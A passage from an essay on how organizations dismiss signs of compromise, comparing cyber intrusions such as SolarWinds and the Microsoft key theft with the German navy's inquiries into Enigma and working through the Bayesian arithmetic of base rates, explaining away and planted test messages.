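The main failure at SingHealth was that people did not pass on an alert. Before 11 June, and during the week of copying, they missed the evidence. Tan treated the database as secure until someone proved otherwise. He does not seem to have argued that the logins were harmless, but for the nine days that mattered, his assumption had much the same effect.

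### A telephone call from the FBI

In September 2015, FBI agent Adrian Hawkins called the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party's national organization, and reached the help desk. He told Yared Tamene, a technical contractor, that hackers linked to the Russian government had compromised at least one of the committee's computers.

Tamene later described the calls in an internal memo, which the New York Times obtained and reported on in December 2016. He looked up the hackers' name online and quickly searched the logs. Hawkins kept calling over the following weeks, but Tamene did not look much harder, partly because he was not certain the caller worked for the FBI. In November, Hawkins told him that one of the committee's computers was communicating with Russia.

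It was reasonable to worry that the FBI agent was an impostor, because impersonating an official is a common way to trick a help desk. But Tamene could easily have checked by calling the FBI on a published number and asking for Hawkins. The German naval staff had no such way to check the message from Switzerland. The quick search of the logs was a weak test, because intruders working for a foreign intelligence service would be expected to escape it.

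The FBI shares the blame. It had information that the committee could not have obtained itself, but for months it relied on telephone calls to a contractor. The committee's leaders learned of the intrusion only in the spring of 2016. By then a second group, from Russian military intelligence, had also broken in, and this group stole the emails that WikiLeaks published in July. Hawkins could not have warned about the second group in 2015, because it had not yet broken in. But a proper investigation that autumn would have put specialists on the network months before the second group got in.

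### The Justice Department and the odd server

The US Justice Department did more with its warning but still did not find the cause. In late May 2020 it detected unusual traffic from a server running a trial of Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, quoting a WIRED investigation, says the software was communicating with an unfamiliar system outside the department.

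Microsoft and the security firm Mandiant both examined the incident. Investigators also asked SolarWinds for help, but its engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code, according to ReversingLabs, a security company that relays the same reporting. *SolarWinds hack in 2020*, a forum post about the article, adds that the investigators and SolarWinds stopped communicating in July without solving the mystery. The department bought the software in August.

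The SolarWinds engineers may have been right that their code had no vulnerability and still have missed the problem. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, usually one that a programmer left by mistake. Russian hackers had put their own code into the product, and the company was distributing it to customers. Engineers looking for their own mistakes can easily miss something an outsider has hidden.

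The investigators were also looking at only one server. Strange behaviour on one machine suggests a local problem, but the same behaviour at several customers would have pointed to the supplier. Pixel Envy's *Inside the SolarWinds Breach* quotes the journalist Kim Zetter, who writes that the security firm Volexity had also stumbled on the campaign. She adds that suspicions grew across the government and the security industry that autumn, but officials who normally talked to outside experts went quiet. By the time Mandiant exposed the campaign in December, the tainted software had infected at least nine federal agencies, as well as Microsoft and Mandiant itself.

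The investigators spent weeks on the problem and brought in two of the companies best placed to solve it, so Schneier on Security is unfair to say that the department did not realize what it had detected "and so ignored it". The purchase in August is harder to defend. ReversingLabs repeats the suggestion that it showed the department was satisfied that there was no further threat. If so, the department reached that conclusion without having explained the anomaly, as the German naval staff did in 1941. But large departments also buy software through offices that may know nothing about an investigation, so the purchase may have gone ahead without anyone deciding that the threat was over.

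### SK Telecom's unexpected restart

A case from 2025 shows that a check can be of little use if it is too narrow. In April, SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, discovered that intruders had stolen data from its subscribers' SIM cards. The country's Ministry of Science and ICT published the findings of a joint investigation in July. The intruders had first planted malicious software in the network in August 2021 and had taken about 27 million subscriber identity numbers.

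The company had come close to finding the intruders in February 2022. When a server restarted unexpectedly, staff investigated, found infected machines and dealt with them. They did not report the infection to the authorities, although the law required it. They also noticed suspicious attempts to log in to a server that managed subscribers' data, but they checked only one of its six logs, which did not show the intruders' successful login.

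The staff read only one of the six logs, and an intruder who had got in would quite possibly have left no trace in it. Finding nothing there should have reassured them only slightly that the infection had gone no further, though they could reasonably have believed they had tested this innocent explanation.

This may not have been state espionage. Security researchers have linked the main malicious program, BPFDoor, to Chinese state hackers, but its code has been public since 2022, so others could have used it. The ministry did not say who was responsible.

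### How the State Department followed up a weak alert

On 15 June 2023 the US State Department's security team noticed unusual access to its email, which ran on Microsoft's servers. The next day a detection rule the team had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, produced several alerts. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes what followed. The board was a US government body of officials and outside experts that investigated major computer attacks.

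The department kept records of which applications opened its mailboxes and how each one normally behaved. Its rules, including one called Big Yellow Taxi, raised an alert when activity didn't match these records. The alerts on Friday 16 June could have reflected normal activity, and Big Yellow Taxi had produced false alarms before. The team still rated the alerts as moderately serious, investigated, and contacted Microsoft the same day.

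By Monday it had confirmed that intruders had got into six accounts, including those of staff preparing the secretary of state's visit to Beijing. The intruders belonged to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and associates with China. They had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, and had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department analysts' evidence on that Friday was in some ways weaker than what Tan had when he returned to work. They had a pattern that might be normal and a rule with a record of false alarms, whereas he had unauthorized logins on several days. But the analysts could ask for help without first declaring a breach. The moderate rating let them take the alert seriously while admitting they might be wrong. They also looked at whose mailboxes were involved, and the link with the Beijing trip made an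 innocent explanation much less likely.

The State Department's rule relied on a log that came only with a more expensive licence, which few of the other victims had bought. The Commerce Department had not, and it learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it had been hacked. Microsoft first told it that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but according to later logs, they first gained access on 6 June. Commerce did not dismiss an alert, because it could not see one without the log. Even organizations with the right log rarely analysed it in detail, so the State Department deserves credit for the three years of work on suspicious mailbox activity that went into its rules.

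### Microsoft and the stolen key

Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had used familiar methods, such as stealing passwords or taking over someone's device. This was reasonable, since many intrusions begin that way, but it also implied that the problem lay with customers rather than with Microsoft's identity system. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected that the intruders were stealing login tokens from phones and other devices. It spent two days gathering as many of them as it could from victims, but this did not explain the intrusion.

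Microsoft discovered the real method on 26 June, ten days after the State Department's call. When someone signs in to Microsoft's email, the identity system issues a token, a digital pass that the mail server accepts in place of a password. The system signs each token with a secret key, and the server checks the signature. The intruders were using tokens that the identity system had never issued but that were signed with a genuine Microsoft key from 2016.

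Whoever held that key could forge sign-in tokens for other people's accounts. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in signature checking meant it also gave access to the email of companies and governments. Captured Enigma keys soon expired, but this key still worked because Microsoft had not retired it in March 2021 as planned. Microsoft changed its consumer keys by hand, and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. It had no automatic warning for old keys that were still in use.

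Once it had seen the forged tokens, Microsoft, unlike the German naval staff in 1941, set out to test explanations far more alarming than its first one. It drew up 46 hypotheses about how the intruders had got the key, including that an insider had stolen it when Microsoft created it, or that a quantum computer had broken the underlying mathematics. Teams then tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could not happen the same way again, and that Microsoft would notice if it did.

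Microsoft also had a good way to tell whether its remedy worked. After it invalidated the key, any further attempt to use it had to be hostile. The intruders kept trying to use it, and they almost immediately began phishing the people whose mail they had been reading, so Microsoft reasonably concluded that it had shut them out.

Microsoft handled its public explanation less well. On 6 September 2023 it wrote that the intruders had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file a computer saves when it crashes. They could have reached such a file in 2021, when they broke into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account. Microsoft had worked out that such a leak was technically possible, but it had found no crash dump containing the key and had no logs showing that anyone had taken one.

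Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that it had realized soon after publication that the statement was inaccurate. It corrected the statement publicly on 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. By the end of the board's review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key.

Like Maertens, Microsoft presented a possible explanation as the probable one, though its explanation was not an innocent one, because it had already admitted that the key was stolen. The crash dump was also a comparatively reassuring answer, because it tied the theft to a single accident and to an intrusion that Microsoft already knew about. Without it, Microsoft could not rule out that the intruders had used a route that was still open or had taken other keys. To its credit, Microsoft kept investigating after it published the explanation,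 but for six months customers who read the post had no way of knowing that its main claim lacked evidence.

### Which cases fit the pattern?

| Case | Who saw the evidence at the time | Whether it reached people who could act | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingHealth | Administrators, but not during the week of copying | It stopped with two security managers for weeks | None stated; the incident manager waited for proof |
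| Democratic National Committee | The FBI | It reached a contractor; leaders heard months later | The caller might be an impostor |
| Justice Department | The department | Yes | None found, though the department may have taken this as clearance |
| SK Telecom | Company staff | Yes, but not the authorities | An infection that the company thought it had dealt with |
| Commerce Department | Nobody there | Only when Microsoft called | None |
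| Microsoft | A customer, the State Department | Yes | Stolen passwords or devices, for ten days |
| State Department | Its own analysts | Yes, the same day | Considered, then rejected after checking |

Only the DNC and SK Telecom come close to explaining away evidence in the strict sense, and both carried out some kind of check. Microsoft at first cleared its own identity system but dropped that theory when the evidence changed. SingHealth and the Justice Department are weaker examples because neither seems to have settled on an innocent cause during the intrusion. None of these organizations repeatedly cleared the same system in formal inquiries, as the German navy did.

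Part of the reason is technical. Unlike someone listening to radio traffic, intruders in a computer network have to log in, run programs and move data, which leaves traces that specialists can often find. The State Department needed four days to confirm its suspicion. At SingHealth and the DNC, much of the delay came before anyone brought in specialists. The Justice Department did call in specialists, but they missed the intruders because the hostile code was inside a product that they had asked its maker to check.

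## When is the innocent explanation the reasonable one?

The State Department's analysts in 2023 and the German naval staff in 1941 both had to weigh their evidence before they knew how the case would end. At that point, the judgment depends on the base rate, which is how common real compromise was before the evidence arrived, and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence was if the system was compromised than if it was not.

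Bayes's rule combines the two numbers. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 per cent, for example, equals odds of 1 to 99.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

British codebreakers relied on the same rule. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that Britain kept secret for decades, calls it the factor principle and illustrates it with a man who died in bed. He supposes that one man in five dies of heart failure, and that two-thirds of those men die in their beds, compared with a quarter of other men. The odds of heart failure start at 1 to 4. Dying in bed multiplies them by 8/3 (two-thirds divided by a quarter), which gives 2 to 3, or a probability of 40 per cent. Heart failure has become more likely, but the man still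 probably died of something else. An innocent explanation can likewise remain more likely than not after real evidence against it.

### Four interrupted meetings

Suppose a navy thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy is reading its cipher. It arranges four meetings at sea by enciphered radio, and an enemy ship turns up at every one. If the enemy were reading the cipher, its ships would turn up at 30 per cent of meetings. If it were not, they would turn up at 10 per cent by chance. Each appearance is therefore three times as likely if the cipher is compromised.

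| Incidents counted together | Odds that the cipher is compromised | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| Two | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| Three | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| Four | 81 to 99 | 45% |

It is reasonable for a report to attribute a single incident to chance. After four incidents, the probability that the enemy is reading the cipher is nearly one half, provided the incidents are independent. Independent here means that, for someone who already knew whether the cipher was compromised, one incident would not make the next any more likely.

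Suppose the staff look for the most probable cause of each incident separately, as the German staff did with their four cases in October 1941. Each time, they start from a 1 per cent chance that the cipher is compromised and reach 3 per cent, so they write four reports that each find an innocent cause 97 per cent likely. Each report is right about its own incident, but the fourth should have started from 21 per cent, because the first three incidents had already raised the figure that far. Multiplying the four 97 per cent figures together doesn't correct the error, because the result, about an 89 per cent chance that all is well, would be right only if each meeting had used a different cipher.

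Turing replaced the multiplication with addition by scoring evidence in decibans. Adding 10 decibans multiplies the odds by ten. On this scale, the navy starts 20 decibans below even odds, and each incident adds nearly 5. A clerk could keep the running total on a card and carry it from one inquiry to the next.

The 1 per cent is a guess. Turing guessed some of his starting figures too, and in one example he put the chance that a cipher followed a certain rule at one in five million. Each message that fitted the rule multiplied the odds by 676, so three brought them to about 60 to 1 in its favour. After a fourth, he would have been nearly certain even if his guess had been a hundred times too high. The starting guess matters much more when each incident only triples the odds. After four such incidents, a staff that started at 0.1 per cent would be at 7.5 per cent, and one that started at 5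 per cent would be at 81 per cent. The papers that the German army took from the Polish codebreakers would have justified a higher starting figure for Enigma, if the navy knew of them.

The incidents also have to be a fair sample. Suppose the navy had held twenty meetings and the enemy had missed sixteen. Those sixteen would be evidence too, because an undisturbed meeting is a little less likely if the enemy is reading the cipher (70 per cent) than if it is not (90 per cent). Together they cancel nearly all the effect of the four interruptions, and the estimated probability that the enemy is reading the cipher drops from 45 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. An investigator who pools only the suspicious cases will be alarmed without good reason, so the American codebreakers who counted disturbed U-boat meetings in 1944 were right to compare the 21 disturbed meetings with all 48.

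### One cause for all four

Multiplying the ratios also gives the wrong result when the incidents share some cause other than the cipher. In an example from *The Certainty Factor Model* (2016), Mr Holmes's neighbours, Watson and Mrs Gibbons, both call him about his burglar alarm. Both would have heard the same alarm, so once Watson has called, Holmes should expect Mrs Gibbons to call too, and her call adds little to the case for a burglar.

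Radar could do the same for the navy. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy has a new radar, which would let him find 30 per cent of the meetings without reading the cipher, and that without it he would find only 5 per cent. An enemy who is reading the cipher finds 30 per cent either way. An enemy who can't read it still interrupts 10 per cent of meetings on average, so one incident still triples the odds of compromise. But four incidents now multiply the odds by only about 5 instead of 81, because if the radar exists, four interruptions are as likely with a secure cipher as with a broken one. The probability of compromise is then just under 5 per cent.

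So a staff that blames a shared cause can be right to stay calm after four incidents. But it also has to accept that the same arithmetic raises the chance that the enemy has the radar from 20 per cent to about 96 per cent, and it can look for that radar.

In probability theory, "explaining away" means that finding one cause of the evidence makes another cause less likely, and the term implies no criticism. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2010) illustrates it with a wet pavement, which makes it more likely both that rain has fallen and that the sprinkler is on. Anyone who then sees the sprinkler running should think rain less likely again. In the navy's case, proof that the enemy has the radar lowers the probability of compromise from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, while proof that the enemy does not have it raises the probability to 93 per cent.

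Finding the radar does not lower the figure below 1 per cent. The incidents no longer count as evidence against the cipher, but the radar doesn't show that the cipher is secure, and any reasons the staff had to worry before the first incident remain.

An alternative cause also needs evidence that it was present, not just that it was possible. Pearl (1987), in *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning*, describes a driver who suspects the battery when his car won't start. He should drop that suspicion if he learns that the starter has burned out, but not merely because starters sometimes do. In the navy's case, the 10 per cent figure for meetings interrupted by an enemy without the cipher is as high as it is partly because the enemy might have radar. An investigator who cites that possibility again, without any sign of radar, counts it twice.

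Explaining away means that finding one cause of an effect makes another cause less likely. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the exact condition for it: the likelihood ratio for one cause must be smaller when the other cause is present than when it is absent. This holds when either cause could produce the effect alone, but it can fail when the effect needs both, and finding one cause can then make the other more likely.

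Suppose an aircraft attacks a submarine at night in a remote part of the ocean. Say the chance of such an attack without radar is 1 per cent, whether or not the enemy reads the cipher. With radar alone it is 2 per cent, and with both radar and decrypts it is 20 per cent, because the crew knows where to search and can see in the dark. If the navy thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the radar exists, an attack multiplies the odds of compromise by 4. Once the navy has recovered a radar set from a crashed bomber, the same attack multiplies them by 10. The Allies did combine decrypts with radar in this way, so the German discovery of the Rotterdam radar should have made attacks in the emptiest waters look more suspicious.

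Experiments suggest that people generally explain away too little. Ambuehl and colleagues describe one in which Morris and Larrick gave people an essay supporting Fidel Castro. There was a 50 per cent chance that its author had chosen his side freely, and otherwise he had been assigned one at random. If free authors write what they believe, a supporter of Castro is three times as likely as anyone else to produce such an essay, the same ratio as for one of the navy's incidents. Readers who learned that the side was assigned should have gone back to what they believed before reading the essay. Their belief that the author favoured Castro did fall significantly, but across many such experiments people typically adjust less than Bayes's rule requires. If investigators are like these subjects, the speed with which the German navy's inquiries dropped the possibility of decryption needs further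 explanation.

### Which belief gives way

One possible explanation is that they trusted the cipher very strongly to begin with. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) starts from the point that no prediction rests on a single belief. To predict the path of Uranus, astronomers had to assume both that Newton's theory of gravity was right and that they knew of every planet large enough to disturb Uranus. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier and Adams kept Newton's theory and gave up the other assumption, and a year later observers found Neptune. Le Verrier tried the same thing with Mercury, proposing a planet called Vulcan. He died convinced that Vulcan existed, but it did not, and Newton's theory had to be replaced.

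Beliefs like the one about undiscovered planets are auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, most of the blame should fall on whichever belief was weaker beforehand. The navy is 99 per cent sure that its cipher is secure and 80 per cent sure that the enemy has no new radar, and together these beliefs predict quiet meetings. For a failure that rules out the combination and nothing else, Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

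P(h given d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a given h)) ÷ (1 − P(a given h) × P(h))

Here h is the central belief, a is the auxiliary one and d is the failed prediction. The navy's figures give 0.99 × 0.2 ÷ 0.208, or 95 per cent. This matches the earlier result because four incidents nearly rule out the combination of a secure cipher and no radar. Confidence in the cipher falls only from 99 per cent to 95, while confidence that there is no radar falls from 80 per cent to 4. A staff that began at 50 per cent on the cipher would have fallen to 17. A staff that was 99 per cent sure of both beliefs would have had to doubt them equally, leaving its confidence in the cipher at about 50 per cent.

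Officers can therefore still trust their cipher after a run of failures without having made a logical error or indulged in wishful thinking. Gershman does not deny that wishful thinking exists, and he considers it an open question whether people really are rational in this way, but he describes an experiment in which they adjusted their learning in the rational direction. Players chose between two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold. Some knew that a bandit would sometimes replace the contents with rocks, and others that a tycoon would sometimes replace them with gold. Players who knew about the bandit learned less from finding rocks, which is sensible because he might have put them there. Commanders who know that the enemy has good radar should likewise learn less about their cipher from a missed convoy.

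The weak point is the assumption that some remaining explanation fits the failure perfectly. People can always invent one that does, such as a location device that no U-boat can detect. *When Rituals Fail* gives the example of believers who blame a failed rainmaking ritual on someone who has broken a taboo, which they could do after any number of dry seasons. Bayes's rule offers some protection, because an explanation invented to fit the failure ought to start with a low probability, but the people who need the explanation also assign that probability. Astronomers eventually saw Neptune through a telescope, and an investigator who needs a radar, a spy or a careless clerk to save the cipher likewise has to find one.

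### Replacing a system that is probably secure

What the staff should believe is a separate question from what they should do. Suppose the navy would lose 50 times as much from an undetected compromise as from replacing the cipher. If the loss from replacement is 1, the expected loss from keeping the cipher is 50 times the probability of compromise. Replacement is therefore the better choice whenever that probability is above 1 in 50, or 2 per cent.

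At the base rate, the chance that the enemy is reading the cipher is 1 per cent, and the navy should leave the cipher alone. A single incident raises the chance to 3 per cent, and the navy should then replace the cipher even though it is probably secure. Even when radar may account for all four incidents, the chance is 5 per cent, more than twice the threshold for replacement. Maertens and his colleagues kept asking whether the enemy was reading Enigma. With stakes like these, a staff should not keep using the machine just because the answer is probably no.

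The threshold for replacing a code rises from 2 per cent to 10 if a compromise would do only ten times as much harm as the replacement. It rises from 2 per cent to 4 if the replacement has only an even chance of shutting the enemy out. The German navy's separate Triton key, for example, failed to shut the British out in 1941. Sometimes no replacement is available. The Admiralty had no spare codebook for its convoys in 1942, so for a time it could hardly have replaced Naval Cypher No. 3. A 3 per cent chance of betrayal may justify printing new key lists, but it can't justify treating an officer as a spy.

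### What a planted message is worth

The navy can also get better evidence by sending an enciphered message about a fake meeting, at a place where the enemy has no other reason to go, and watching who comes. Suppose an enemy who reads the message would send a ship 50 per cent of the time, and a ship would come by chance 1 per cent of the time. A visit then multiplies the odds of compromise by 50. If no ship comes, the odds fall by about half.

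| Estimate before the test | Chance that an enemy who reads the message reacts | Estimate after a visit | Estimate after no visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50% | 98% | 29% |
| 45% | 5% | 80% | 44% |
| 3% | 50% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 5% | 13% | 2.8% |

A visit would almost prove that the enemy was reading the navy's messages, but the absence of one is weak evidence that it wasn't, because an enemy who had read the message would stay away half the time. Starting from a 45 per cent probability that its messages were being read, the navy would need six independent trials without a visit to get below 2 per cent. A visit would be weaker evidence in waters where stray ships were more common. If one turned up 10 per cent of the time, a visit would multiply the odds by only 5.

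At 45 per cent, with a threshold of 2 per cent, the navy shouldn't wait for the test, because it would replace the cipher after either result. The message is much more useful after the first incident, when the estimate is 3 per cent. Silence would then lower the estimate to 1.5 per cent, and the navy could reasonably keep the cipher. Ignoring any losses while it waits, the navy would save on average about a quarter of the price of a replacement, so the test is worth running if it costs less than that. A test at 45 per cent makes sense for an organization in the Admiralty's position, where replacement is so slow or expensive that estimates of 29 per cent and 98 per cent would call for different decisions.

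All this assumes that the enemy takes the bait. A careful enemy may suspect a trap, or may refuse to act on any message until he has a cover story. If he would send a ship only 5 per cent of the time, silence lowers the estimate from 45 per cent to 44. Repeating the test would not help much, since an enemy who recognized the first message as bait would probably recognize the next. If he would send a ship only 1 per cent of the time, the test would be worthless, because one would turn up that often by chance. The CIA's probes of its communications in 1985 had this weakness. A navy can learn more from silence by planting something an enemy could hardly ignore, such as the route of a valuable convoy.

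### If most suspicions are wrong

Real compromises are rare, so most suspicions are mistaken, and an organization that pursues every one will exhaust its staff and teach them to ignore warnings. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical small computer installation that records 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm over one harmless event in 100,000 would produce about one false alarm a day, so two alarms in three would be real. If it raised a false alarm over one harmless event in 1,000, it would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

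Axelsson expected operators to lose faith in a detector once half its alarms were false, if not sooner. He based this on studies of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had yet run such experiments with intrusion alarms.

The objection is right that a single alarm rarely justifies concluding that an intruder has got in. But an operator who dismissed all 102 of the day's alarms would be right about 100 of them and miss both intrusions. A low base rate is therefore a reason to run a quick check before deciding either way. Suppose a second check, independent of the detector, flags 90 per cent of the real intrusions and only 5 per cent of the false alarms. It would leave about seven alarms a day, roughly a quarter of them real, which is few enough for a specialist to investigate. The State Department's analysts did something similar when they looked at whose mailboxes were involved.

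It also helps to know what usually causes false alarms. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a finding about a standard puzzle in which people judge how likely a woman is to have cancer after a positive mammogram. People are less prone to neglect the base rate when they are told that benign cysts can also cause a positive result. The State Department's records of normal activity helped its analysts in the same way.

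A check, or a whole inquiry, is useful only to the extent that it can distinguish a compromised system from a sound one. Suppose an inquiry that never tests the cipher would clear a sound one 95 per cent of the time and a broken one 90 per cent of the time. If the estimated chance that the cipher is broken was 45 per cent, an all-clear lowers it only to 44 per cent. The navy's later investigations of Enigma probably added even less than this, because they mostly covered the same questions as the earlier ones, yet Stummel was reassured by how many there had been.

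## Why do inquiries settle on the comfortable answer?

A staff that starts out very sure of its cipher can reasonably blame radar for a run of losses. But its confidence should weaken if the losses continue and nobody finds the radar, a spy or a careless clerk to explain them. The German navy repeatedly regained its confidence, usually with the help of an inquiry.

General accounts of disaster explain only part of this. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes a period in which people filter out warning signals or fail to recognize them, so that problems build up until the organization fails. That fits SingHealth fairly well but the German navy less well, because Dönitz recognized the signals and the naval staff investigated them. The trouble came afterwards, partly from the enemy's actions and probably also from who conducted the inquiries and what they took for granted.

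### Investigators who answer for the system

Maertens ran naval communications, and Stummel was responsible for the security of the naval ciphers. Between them they conducted most of the known inquiries into Enigma. A finding that the British could break it would have meant that their own departments had been failing at one of their main duties, possibly for years.

Such a motive is rarely written down, so the evidence for it is indirect. The best evidence is the contrast with Dönitz, who lost the submarines but was not responsible for the cipher. Between 1941 and 1943 he repeatedly raised the suspicion that it had been compromised, and the people who ran the ciphers kept telling him the suspicion was unfounded.

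They may not have been protecting themselves deliberately. Thimbleby points out that people who have worked hard to make a system more elaborate find it hard to see that the effort may have been misdirected, and even harder to admit it. He links this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief conflicts with something they have done.

On the other hand, the people who understand a cipher machine well enough to judge it are usually those who work with it. An inquiry without them would have been less biased but also less competent. People responsible for a system also did not always judge it favourably. The army's cryptographers had good reason to defend the army's Enigma, yet by the summer of 1944 they had shown how an enemy with enough machinery could solve it. Lieutenant Frowein did much the same for the navy's Enigma. They were all trying to break the machine, whereas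 Maertens was trying to explain the loss of ships, which can be done without testing the machine's security.

According to Times Higher Education, the Allies set up specialist teams to attack their own ciphers and check their own radio traffic for mistakes. Members of such a team belong to the organization but succeed when they find a weakness in it.

People sometimes report their own mistakes. In the interview *Sense and Reliability* (Coutu, 2003), the organizational psychologist Karl Weick describes a Redstone missile that went out of control during testing. An engineer told Wernher von Braun, the head of the project, that he might have caused a short circuit. He was right, his report saved an expensive redesign, and von Braun sent him a bottle of champagne. But the engineer was admitting to one slip on one missile, while Maertens would have had to report that the enemy could read the orders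 Dönitz used to control his whole fleet.

### Evidence in separate hands

In *Delusions of Intelligence*, Ratcliff blames Enigma's defeat less on a technical flaw than on the failure of an entire intelligence system. The German services had separate codebreaking offices, which competed for money and staff and shared little. One office might spend years on a foreign cipher that another was already reading. Poor coordination was also one reason the same text sometimes went out in several keys, which gave the British cribs.

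Britain centralized its work on breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, where every shift added details from the latest decrypts to one enormous card index. The index let analysts find things that no single message revealed. They could not read the ship *Schorndorf*'s few signals, but they helped to sink her because they had deciphered orders sending two U-boats to support her.

*Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*, three 1977 symposium papers by Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, describes an intelligence failure at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. During the night after the battle, the Admiralty's codebreakers deciphered enough to show which way the German fleet was going home. They were not allowed to tell the British commander at sea. They had to give the information to the operations staff, who did not see its significance and did not pass it on. The British learned from this failure, and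 in the next war the Admiralty had an intelligence centre that could send its conclusions straight to ships.

Meyer's account shows most clearly how fragmentation harmed the inquiries into Enigma. The navy received the message from Switzerland but apparently never heard of the captured Polish papers. The armed forces' cipher office knew about the Poles, although the army withheld the papers from it, and never heard about the message. Meyer blames a 1940 directive from Hitler, which he sourly describes as intended "to keep knowledge from those who needed it". A third piece of evidence came from a member of the army's codebreaking service, who said that the Austrians had sometimes recovered Enigma's daily key before Germany annexed their country in 1938. Meyer found no indication that the army had told anyone else.

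An officer who read these reports together would have seen separate claims that the Austrians, the Poles and the Americans had read Enigma. He would have found it harder to dismiss the latest as one agent's gossip, though a sceptic could have discounted each report on its own.

But splitting up knowledge also protects it. The Germans never learned the Polish method because the Polish officers who talked did not know it. The FBI shared information too widely, and Hanssen found papers about the hunt for a spy on a shared computer system. Kenneth Knowles, who headed the US Navy's Atlantic intelligence section, recalls that only three people at headquarters handled its decrypts, in a small locked room. Perhaps half a dozen senior officers there knew that the decrypts existed, and the operational commands did not.

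But Knowles and his two colleagues also received radio bearings and other evidence about the U-boats, so they could compare them. The Americans had limited how many people knew the secret without dividing the evidence among them. In Germany, no group seems to have held all the evidence about Enigma. The need for secrecy is a good reason to keep an inquiry small, but it does not justify withholding evidence from the investigators.

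Ratcliff's explanation has another limit. In August 1943 the naval staff received the message from Switzerland and fresh reports of ambushed meetings within the same few days, and still judged the cipher secure. The Polish papers might have changed the staff's mind, but it had already given little weight to the evidence it did have.

### "I would have known"

Captain Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, still trusted Enigma in 1970. Three years earlier, a Polish book had revealed that Polish codebreakers had solved it, but former German officers had dismissed the claim as "wishful thinking". According to Ratcliff, Bonatz had spoken to many of his former enemies' specialists since the war and was certain they would have mentioned such a triumph. He also thought that any success against Enigma would have been visible in the Allied signals his service read during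 the war.

The sociologist Ron Westrum called this assumption the fallacy of centrality and discussed it in a 1982 paper on hidden events. An expert believes he is so well placed that he would hear about something if it were happening, so he takes his own ignorance as proof that it isn't. The International UFO Congress, in its notice of a lecture by Westrum, defines a hidden event as one that people widely experience but seldom report.

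One of Westrum's examples was child abuse. In Weick's version of the story, children's doctors and radiologists in Boulder, Colorado, would not consider that parents might be injuring their own children. The doctors started to see the abuse only after social workers joined their teams in the 1960s, told them that it certainly happened, and explained how to protect the children.

Meteorites were an earlier example. Westrum writes in *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies* that the public knew stones fell from the sky but did not understand them. Only scientists could explain the stones, and they first had to be persuaded that there was anything to explain. In *Savants and Social Intelligence*, part of the same paper, he treats the episode more as resistance to the reports themselves than to a new scientific idea. Like the people who had seen stones fall, Dönitz's commanders could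 report what happened, in their case that an enemy had come to an empty stretch of ocean, but they depended on specialists to say what it meant.

Bonatz's argument was better than it sounds, because the Allies had proved the leak in Naval Cypher No. 3 in the way he had in mind, by reading the enemy's signals and looking for traces of their own. But he overestimated how much of the Allied traffic he could see. The Germans believed the best Allied cipher machines were unbreakable, so they put little effort into attacking them and never read their traffic. The US Navy sent decrypts to Knowles by secure teleprinter. Bonatz's service did read many reports of U-boat positions, but those gave direction finding as the source.

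A weakness of Westrum's idea is that it can be used to defend any claim. In his own lecture, he presented UFOs as a third hidden event, alongside meteorites and battered children. Anyone who believes in flying saucers can say that the experts have seen no good evidence because they are too sure they would have seen it. "I would have known" is also often a sound inference. An astronomer who says she would have noticed a second moon is right. The inference depends on how much the expert is in a position to see, which the expert can check. Bonatz could have asked which Allied ciphers his service had never read, and whether the Allies would have trusted such a secret to any of the ciphers it had read.

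### Getting used to it

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 with seals it knew were imperfect. The designers had not intended hot gas to damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. When a shuttle came back with a damaged seal, engineers studied the problem and decided that the flight had been safe enough. Each later shuttle that came back made a little more damage seem acceptable. Then a seal failed on a cold morning and seven people died. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of damage the normalization of deviance.

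At NASA, according to a book review from the National Safety Council, safety staff had to prove that a launch must stop, while the people who wanted to launch did not have to prove that all was well. The German navy assigned the burden of proof in the same way. Dönitz would have had to show that the enemy was reading Enigma, but Maertens needed only to show that something else could have caused the losses. Each time he did so, he added another verdict in Enigma's favour, until Stummel could cite the inquiries themselves as proof that it was secure.

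Success can mislead people in much the same way when the failures leave no witnesses. Thimbleby describes British bomber crews who believed they could avoid detection by switching on a transmitter meant to identify them to their own side. The crews who came home had used it, which seemed to confirm the belief. Nobody thought about what the missing crews might have reported. The British discovered this error, which was much like the Germans', because they had another source. Enigma decrypts later showed that the transmissions were getting bombers shot down.

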